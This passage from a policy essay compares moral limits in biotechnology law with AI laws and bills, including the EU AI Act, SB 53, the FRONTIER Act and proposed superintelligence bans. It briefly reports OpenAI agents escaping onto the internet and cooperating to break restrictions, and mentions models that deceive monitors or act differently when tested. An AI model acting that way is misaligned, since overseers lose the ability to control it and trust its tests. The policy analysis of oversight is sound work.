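The United States tried to protect embryos by limiting public funding for research. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. In 1999 government lawyers concluded that federal money could still pay for work on embryonic stem cells if someone else had paid to destroy the embryos. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted funding to cell lines that already existed, so that federal money would not encourage further destruction. Privately funded scientists could still make new lines, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. Barack Obama lifted Bush's restriction in 2009, but Congress's ban remains.

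In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American research on these cells fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level after Bush's decision. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Research then recovered, largely through leading universities and scientists who worked with foreign partners.

### What the limits achieved and cost

| | Norway's test | EU opt-outs | UK embryo limit | US funding limits |
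|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the law expresses the moral ground | As criteria for approval | As optional grounds, needed only if the company objects | As a number of days | As a ban on spending |
| Who decides hard cases | Ministers, with expert advice | National governments, subject to the courts | Parliament | Presidents and government lawyers |
| Whether the line held | Parliament narrowed it in 2025 | Yes, but a new law exempts some plants | Yes, since 1990 | Officials found a way round it, then relaxed it |
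| Main cost | Few products and little field research | Farmers cannot grow MON 810 | Scientists cannot study the third and fourth weeks | Less research for several years |
| Whether research moved abroad | Possibly | Possibly | No clear evidence | Partly, through foreign partners |

The UK limit has been the most stable, partly because inspectors can check a date without deciding what an embryo is worth, which was Warnock's reason for choosing a number. Norwegian officials had to judge social benefit separately for each product, and the council and the Environment Agency reached opposite conclusions about the same maize. Officials could consider facts that nobody had foreseen in 1993, but companies could not predict the result.

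The British limit lasted partly because it was set as a number, and partly because it hardly restricted scientists for most of its life. The Norwegian maize ban also required little sacrifice, since nobody there wanted the product. These cases are good evidence that a legislature can maintain a moral limit when the sacrifice is small, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the sacrifice is large. The British limit came under serious pressure soon after it began to restrict what scientists could do.

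It is hard to say how much research these laws drove away. Bioteknologirådet, Norway's biotechnology council, reports that EU countries approved 45 field trials of modified plants between 2015 and 2022, while the United States approves more than 1,000 a year. Most of Europe's trials were in Sweden, Spain and the United Kingdom. Sweden, Spain and England had not opted out of MON 810, so hostile governments may have discouraged research as well as farming. But the EU's ordinary rules are strict everywhere, and companies have little reason to test crops they don't expect to sell. The council warns that researchers may have moved away or avoided the field, but it gives no figure.

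In Britain, the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports a longer limit, says the rule discourages even projects that would stop just short of day 14. Hamm has warned that the country risks "falling behind" in fertility research if its regulations do not keep up (Progress Educational Trust's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*). Many other jurisdictions adopted the same limit (Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research*), so a scientist who wanted to go past 14 days has so far had few obvious places to go. If the Netherlands moves to 28 days first, Britain will learn how much the shared limit had kept this research from moving abroad.

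### How far the comparison with AI holds

Laws that regulate AI models above a certain amount of training computation resemble the 14-day limit on embryo research, because officials only have to check a number. But embryos always reach the same stage of development by day 14, while developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations may therefore be harmless when a law passes, but one trained with the same amount a few years later may be dangerous. Legislators would have to keep revising the threshold, and companies could lobby to weaken it each time.

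They would also have less time. Britain set its limit decades before scientists could reach it, when no company was making money from work beyond it. AI companies already sell the products that many proposed limits would affect. A ban on superintelligence could still come before the technology does, but perhaps by only a year or two.

American stem-cell scientists got round limits on federal funding by using private and state money. Limits on public funding would be an unreliable way to control frontier AI too, because private companies already pay for most of it. The British limit, by contrast, applies to every laboratory regardless of funding.

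Copying makes AI models harder to control than modified plants. Plants reproduce too, which is why Norway worried about spilled rapeseed, but they take a season to grow and stand in fields where inspectors can find them. Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them within hours and run them in another country. Regulators have a better chance during training, because a frontier model requires a very large data centre and only a few companies can afford one. Frontier training may therefore be easier to monitor than embryo research.

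Advanced AI also differs from genetically modified crops and embryo research in its military value. No country becomes more vulnerable to its neighbours by refusing to grow MON 810 maize or by stopping embryo research at day 14, but a government that limits advanced AI may fear that a rival will use the technology to build weapons or break into the country's computers. Many governments copied the 14-day rule from one another, but this fear makes them less willing to copy limits on AI.

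The comparison also depends on what a limit is for, because some limits serve their purpose even if other countries do not adopt them. Britain protects the embryos in British laboratories even if another country allows research to day 28, and Norway can refuse to take part in a trade it considers wrong even if the trade continues elsewhere. A country could likewise keep human judges in its own courts whatever other countries do, but a system built abroad could still defeat the purpose of a national ban on AI systems able to take over government.

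## The grounds on which AI laws and bills rest

Members of Britain's House of Lords have also compared a limit on advanced AI with the 14-day rule. In a January 2026 debate on superintelligence, one peer recalled Baroness Harding's point that the Warnock committee had helped to set a global standard before scientists could reach the limit (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Legislators in Britain and the United States have since proposed bans on superintelligence. Most AI laws in force are narrower, and they differ in which harms they count and whether they require anyone to weigh those harms against benefits.

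### Dignity and rights in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Companies and public bodies may not use it to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting. They may not use it to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile, or to collect images of faces indiscriminately from the internet for a recognition database. Amendments agreed in 2026 add a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. The Act's preamble justifies the original bans on the ground that these practices contradict EU values, including human dignity, freedom, equality and democracy.

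Some of these bans satisfy Mill's harm principle. A manipulative system is illegal only if it distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on inferring workers' emotions doesn't require harm. An employer who uses software to detect boredom in employees' faces breaks the law even if the software is right and nobody loses a job over it, unless the purpose is medical or for safety. The preamble justifies this ban on the grounds that the science behind such software is doubtful and that employers have power over their staff, and the second reason would still apply if the software became reliable.

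The EU's AI Act bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find a kidnapped person, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use. Legislators weighed lives against privacy and wrote the result into the statute without putting a price on either. A police chief who wants to use face recognition against shoplifting cannot get another exception by showing that it would save money.

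Cost did influence other parts of the Act. After companies complained about the burden, the 2026 amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027, but left the bans in force.

### Harm to society as a whole

The Act treats general-purpose models differently, requiring developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risk". This includes foreseeable harm that could spread widely and affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition covers the kind of harm that Smuha thought individual complaints would miss, such as people becoming afraid to attend protests. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

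A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet this duty. For each risk, a developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. In biology, for example, a lower tier might cover models that can explain textbook virology, and a higher one models that could guide a beginner through making a virus. The developer decides which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards, then adds a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it believes. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take further steps, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

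The developer does not have to put a money value on the virus or compare it with the model's profits. The tiers work somewhat like a risk ceiling, which is a maximum probability of a stated harm that an activity may not exceed, regardless of its benefits. But the tiers usually measure a model's ability instead of the probability of harm, and each developer chooses its own, so a company in a hurry has a reason to choose lenient ones. The European Commission can challenge that choice, but the Code sets no common level for officials to enforce.

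Tiers also suit some harms better than others. The Code requires developers to consider four risks in every case: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Testers can check whether a model can break into a computer. It is much harder to say how capable a model must be before it makes voters doubt genuine news footage, because that depends on how millions of people use the model. The Code lets developers use other criteria where tiers don't fit, but for diffuse harms those criteria may amount to a written judgement by the company that wants to release the model.

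### Shared values in a treaty and in Chinese rules

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each country that joins to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These grounds are openly political, and the treaty doesn't require the country to estimate the cost of a ban or to adopt one. The treaty also leaves out national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security, which excludes some of the most dangerous uses.

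A British minister told the Lords that the convention "grounds AI in our shared values" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a debate the following week, Lord Clement-Jones called these "fine words" and pointed out that the convention would impose binding duties on Britain, including on transparency, accountability and remedies (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It is easier to agree on shared values in general than on which specific uses of AI a government should forbid.

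In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users, and it issued final rules in 2026. The draft told providers to use training data that reflected "core socialist values" and traditional Chinese culture. It barred them from aiming to replace users' social contacts, control their minds or make them dependent. It also required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and banned them from offering elderly people an imitation of a relative.

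These are moral and cultural reasons in Devlin's sense, since the regulator was defending a way of life as well as preventing injury. Several of the rules are sensible. A reminder after two hours, for example, interferes far less with an adult's choices than a limit of an hour a day. But the draft also banned content that harmed national honour or spread rumours, and officials could use those bans against political criticism. Voters cannot remove the regulator, so its rules lack the authority that Waldron finds in a fair vote. A democratic legislature could adopt the ban on designing for dependence without adopting the official culture, because the harm to users is enough to justify that ban.

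### Fifty victims or a billion dollars

American laws on frontier models do not cover culture. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Both define a catastrophe by the number of victims or the amount of damage. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 victims, then amended the law to follow California's more closely. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Their bill uses almost the same definition.

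| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | Same | Same |
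| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | In committee, with a new version in preparation |

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The FRONTIER Act adds help with cyber weapons to the first category.

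The thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion in these laws determine which risks a company must plan for. Dividing one by the other gives $20 million per victim, twice the usual value of a statistical life, but legislators did not allow developers to trade lives for money at that rate. A company that saves $2 billion by risking 51 lives still has to plan for that risk. Using deaths and dollars makes the definition easier to apply without requiring anyone to convert one into the other.

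The definition excludes harm that builds up through many small events. If criminals used a model to defraud 250,000 people of $5,000 each, the victims would lose $1.25 billion, but probably not in a single incident. It also excludes losses that are neither injury nor property damage, so a nonviolent AI takeover of government would not count as a catastrophe. The same legal label covers a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of extinction.

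There are good reasons for a narrow definition. Investigators can count deaths, but developers have little idea what to test for when a law refers to "the society as a whole". Other laws already deal with fraud and discrimination. But the duties are mostly to plan, publish and report, so legislators could have added loss of control over public institutions to the list without stopping any company from releasing a useful model.

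### The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than the state laws by defining how much protection is enough. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits "outweigh" its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether they meet this standard.

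This is a cost-benefit test, though the bill doesn't say that either side must be in money. A verifier could compare cures with deaths in words. But it is an odd test, because it looks at the model's total benefits rather than at what each extra precaution would achieve. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and carries a 1 per cent chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is

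1% × 100,000 × $10,000,000 = $10 billion

The benefits outweigh the risk ten times over, so the model passes. If another $10 million of testing would halve the risk, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the testing, because it would save an expected $5 billion. The bill's definition would not require it, because the model is already acceptable. The definition therefore allows more useful models to pose more avoidable danger, and defenders of pricing should object to this as strongly as critics of pricing do.

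The bill's emergency power uses a different standard. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't mention weighing that risk against the model's benefits at that stage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on this ground. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

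The 10^26 threshold is also flawed because the official in charge could raise it but not lower it, even though the bill requires that official to consider advances in efficiency. Only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computation.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes him as saying that Congress must regulate "without undermining American innovation" and protect Americans from catastrophic risk. Trahan's reasons were similar. She had supported an earlier draft of the bill after Anthropic announced the capabilities of its Mythos model, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. The bill therefore aims to save lives and property at a cost the industry can bear, and its stated aims do not include protecting dignity or democracy.

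### Whether states could go further

The June draft, which Obernolte and Trahan called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". When the sponsors divided the draft into separate bills, they put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. Its override was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk.

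That override would leave most moral limits on AI in place. States could still protect children, decide how their own agencies buy and use AI, and regulate the businesses that use it. A state could therefore bar software from sentencing defendants but could not require a developer to have a stronger plan against pandemics. Congress would take over regulation of the harms that can be counted, and states could still act on many of the others.

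On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Under this "floor preemption", the federal law would displace only weaker state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The same article raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The comparison is simple when a state shortens a reporting deadline, but harder when it drops one of the federal duties and adds a ban of its own, because a judge would have to decide which law protects people more when the two may protect different things.

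Industry wants one standard. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told a conference on 1 December that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses. That complaint is fair for many AI laws but weak for these, because a company that can train a model with 10^26 operations is not small. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

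Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text of the new version. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

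### Bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

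Sanders and Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence for reasons of both safety and self-government. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders said that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and that the world's people must determine it. Casar said that superintelligence could risk "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". They cited an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but it is not evidence that the next loss of control would kill anyone.

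Some of the bill's supporters work for AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cerón Uribe's argument rests only on the view that nobody is entitled to take such a gamble for everyone else, so it does not require a high probability of disaster.

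Sanders has proposed another bill, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on more openly social grounds. It would halt construction of AI data centres until safeguards ensure, among other things, that AI's economic gains reach workers as well as the owners of technology companies. The pause would give democracy "a chance to catch up", according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. This aim would count for little in a standard cost-benefit analysis, which leaves out who gains and who loses.

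In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted it. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that government must treat the threat from superintelligence as "a national security priority", and that Britain should raise AI safety when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its danger to the state, as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The draft lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, but not Parliament, the courts or the voters. The ban might therefore not cover a system that made elections meaningless but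 left the police and ministers in place, unless a court accepted that it had subverted the government too.

The draft also rejects the FRONTIER Act's way of judging risk. A developer accused of deliberately building superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind", and could go to prison for life. For lesser precautions, ministers would have to give Parliament a written statement explaining how each one reduces a specified danger and why together they restrict no more than necessary, and review that statement at least every six months. Legislators could test this reasoning without putting a monetary value on survival.

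Neither ban is close to becoming law. The British government will not back Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bills from individual members very rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The American bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors can then try again with a Democratic majority. But Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he seemed to be using the word for AI in general. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats will have about 60 per cent of the House and 56 of the Senate's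 100 seats.

### Whether the bans would catch AI already in use

The American sponsors changed their definition before they introduced the bill. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Many current models arguably fit that description. The summary issued with the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity.

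That is narrower, but the summary leaves unclear whether "human" means an average person or the best experts. If it means an average person, a model that writes better code, essays and legal summaries than most adults might already qualify. The Future of Life Institute avoided this ambiguity in its poll by specifying the best humans.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, found a larger problem. The bill also bans any system with one of six listed "precursor" traits, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or use those models. It would also punish reckless violations as well as intentional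 ones.

Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could dispute whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

The sponsors may want the bill to cover some current systems, since their new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. That is a defensible policy, but the bill's title describes a ban on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Voters who told pollsters they opposed superintelligence did not agree to outlaw a model they use at work.

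The objection is weaker against the British draft but still applies. The draft lets people keep using a model that can already break into computers or manipulate people, provided it cannot overpower the authorities. But deliberately and materially improving one of those skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. A company that trained a model to find security flaws so that others could fix them might risk prosecution, because much of the same skill is useful for attacks.

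Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The present bill uses that term once, without defining it. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would only require developers to disclose such work and submit it to audits, according to Lau and colleagues. ControlAI's draft would ban automated AI research only when a system chooses or influences the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could use AI to write code for its next model if its researchers approved the goals and methods before each of those stages.

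## Applying non-monetised standards to a frontier model

Legislators who write their own limit on AI can choose among several standards, which can lead to different decisions on the same facts. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to release a new frontier model to the public. Legislators fear that someone will use it to make a virus that kills one million people, and they are considering a law that would let only vetted laboratories use the model. The law would cost $20 billion a year in lost benefits.

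### Where break-even analysis stops

At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion. The law is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points:

$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.002

A legislator should vote for the law if she thinks it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.05 per cent a year, and against it if she thinks it would cut the risk from 0.03 to 0.01 per cent. Legislators who disagree about these figures can't learn from experience who is right. Even if the risk were 0.2 per cent a year, a century would have an 82 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe. It would take about 1,500 years without one to be 95 per cent confident that the annual risk was below 0.2 per cent.

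Testers can find out whether the model helps a beginner make a virus, but the probability of harm also depends on how many people want to make one and how often the police stop them. Experts' guesses do not supply that probability. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Amodei has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent, but that figure is not an estimate of what any one law would change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. If he is right, legislators need to know how much each choice lowers the risk, which is harder to estimate than the total.

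The example can also include a diffuse harm, in which benefit offices and courts let the model draft their decisions and gradually stop employing people who could decide without it. Nobody has a figure for this loss. If each of 250 million adults would pay $10 a year to prevent it, the total is $2.5 billion, and the law needs to cut the risk of the virus by only 0.175 percentage points. If they would each demand $100 to accept the loss, the total is $25 billion, and the law passes the cost-benefit test even if nobody ever makes a virus. Surveys often find gaps that wide, so whether the law passes the test could depend on which question the analyst asks.

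Legislators could use one of four other standards instead.

| Standard | What the statute must define | What the developer must show | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | The harm and its highest acceptable probability | That the model's risk is below the ceiling | An agency, advised by independent evaluators | Nobody can estimate the risk well enough |
| Feasibility standard | Which risks are significant, and what counts as feasible | That it uses every workable safeguard | An agency, subject to the courts | The best safeguards may be too weak |
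| Social-utility test | What counts as a benefit to society | Who needs the model, and what it would do to public institutions | Ministers, advised by a council | Companies cannot predict the result |
| Fixed ban | The forbidden act or ability | That the model falls outside the ban | The legislature, then prosecutors and courts | The ban covers too much or too little |

### How regulators set a risk ceiling

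Aviation regulators have used risk ceilings for decades. Under US guidance, any one fault that would bring down an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this number partly on accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident in every million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults of this kind, and divided the risk among them:

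(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of accidental death that people living near a reactor already face. This limit is about 5 in 10 million a year.

Legislators could apply the nuclear goal to the invented model. If all 340 million Americans were equally likely to be among the million dead, each person's risk would be the probability of the catastrophe divided by 340. The goal would then allow a yearly probability of about 0.017 per cent, or 1 in 6,000. Legislators might want a lower ceiling, because a country would find it much harder to recover from a million deaths at once than from the same number spread over many years.

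Suppose the best estimate of the model's risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the law would remove all of it. The law fails a cost-benefit test, because it would have to reduce risk by twice as much to break even. The ceiling justifies the law, because the unrestricted model's risk is about six times the limit. If the best estimate were 0.01 per cent, the ceiling would let the developer release the model without taking even cheap extra precautions. The FRONTIER Act's test has the same flaw. British safety regulators avoid it by combining the ceiling with another duty. A nuclear operator whose risk is below the ceiling must keep reducing it until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

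A ceiling also has to cover all models together. If ten developers each released a model with a 1-in-6,000 risk, the combined risk would be about 1 in 600.

The harder problem is getting evidence that a model meets the standard. Aircraft engineers test parts and multiply their failure rates. If a hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup is equally reliable, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion. The calculation is wrong if a single fault can disable both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar reliance on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm. But a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive them all. Unlike an aircraft part, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

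Nobody can yet show that a frontier model's risk is below 1 in 6,000. If the developer has to prove it, the ceiling is in effect a ban until the science improves. If the agency has to prove that the risk is higher, the ceiling will rarely stop anything. A ceiling therefore still requires a probability, but it can make the developer responsible for producing one.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way round this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would state how much risk is too much, use that to work out which abilities are too dangerous, and base their decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. The three thought regulators should eventually set the limits on risk. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before building one, as physicists had calculated whether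 the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Representative Ro Khanna has asked Amodei to publish his estimate of the probability of doom, according to the Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Voters would learn something from an executive's personal estimate, but it would not show that a particular model was safe.

### What a developer could show

In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that governments require technical testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does. On 30 November he published five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

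- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
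- The authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

The last principle resembles the method that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend. The developer of the invented model would have to show either that it cannot guide a beginner to a working virus, or that its safeguards meet the standard for models that can. Nobody would have to estimate a yearly probability. The agency would still have to decide how good the safeguards must be, which depends on how much risk it will accept.

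The developer could present its evidence in a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as a comprehensive, structured and evidence-based argument about risk. For the invented model, the main claim might be that releasing it would not materially help anyone make a pandemic virus. The developer would support this with narrower claims that beginners with the model did no better in a laboratory than beginners without it, that monitors catch nearly all dangerous requests, and that thieves cannot copy the model's files. Outsiders could challenge each claim. For example, if thieves can copy the files, they can use the model without being monitored, however well the company monitors its customers.

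In an assessment now under way at OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will spend four months examining four claims, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They include the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that people could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

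OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Its September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, and not release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs AI agents.

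Those managers all work for the company that wants to train the model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A statute could require the same document and give an agency the veto.

### Feasibility, social benefit and fixed bans

Under a feasibility standard, once the agency had found the risk of a virus significant, it would mainly investigate what developers can do. Developers' own conduct is good evidence of this. OpenAI's expanded monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by an estimated 20 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The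 agency could reasonably require similar precautions of every frontier developer.

It would have more trouble defending the vetted-laboratories law. The statute would have to count withholding a model as a feasible safeguard, which most companies would dispute. Otherwise, a developer that used the best safeguards available would have complied, even if a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent remained.

A social-utility test like Norway's is better suited to the diffuse harm. Ministers could ask how many public bodies would use the model, whether officials could overrule it, and how long those bodies would need to return to human decisions. If 30 benefit offices planned to replace their caseworkers within two years, ministers could refuse approval or require the offices to keep enough staff. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not know who will use it or what for, so it could only guess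 at the answers. The test would work better if each public body had to apply it before adopting the model. The test helps little with the virus, because an advisory council cannot estimate the probability better than anyone else.

With a fixed ban, legislators make the hardest decision themselves. They could forbid the release of any model that can guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. The invented model would be illegal if it had that ability, however good its safeguards were and whatever the public lost. If someone later developed a reliable safeguard, only the legislature could change the rule. Sanders, whose bill would ban superintelligence, defends this firmness by comparing AI development to racing towards a cliff: "You hit the brakes" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*). His argument is strong if he is right about the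 danger, but the ban costs $20 billion a year even if the danger is much less likely than he thinks.

Amodei's waiting period would temporarily ban one use of a model but still let customers use it for other things. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety and security research. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told reporters that the proposed waits were "too fast" and would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Sixty days would give researchers time to run more tests, but a fixed number of days cannot guarantee that they will understand the results.

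### Vague wording and arbitrary lines

Companies' own standards show how vague a safety rule can be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from 2025, requires the company to ensure that risks are "sufficiently minimized" before it releases a highly capable model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", but also warns against overly broad powers. The developer of the invented model could not tell from either phrase whether a risk of 0.1 per cent a year is too much. An official could use such wording to approve a favoured company's model and block a rival's.

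Defenders of flexible standards can reply that the law has always used phrases such as "reasonable care", and that courts have clarified them case by case. But courts learned from thousands of accidents, and pandemics are too harmful to learn from in the same way. It would be better for the statute to state the general standard and require the agency to publish specific tests before applying them. Criminal penalties need even clearer wording, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that people cannot understand.

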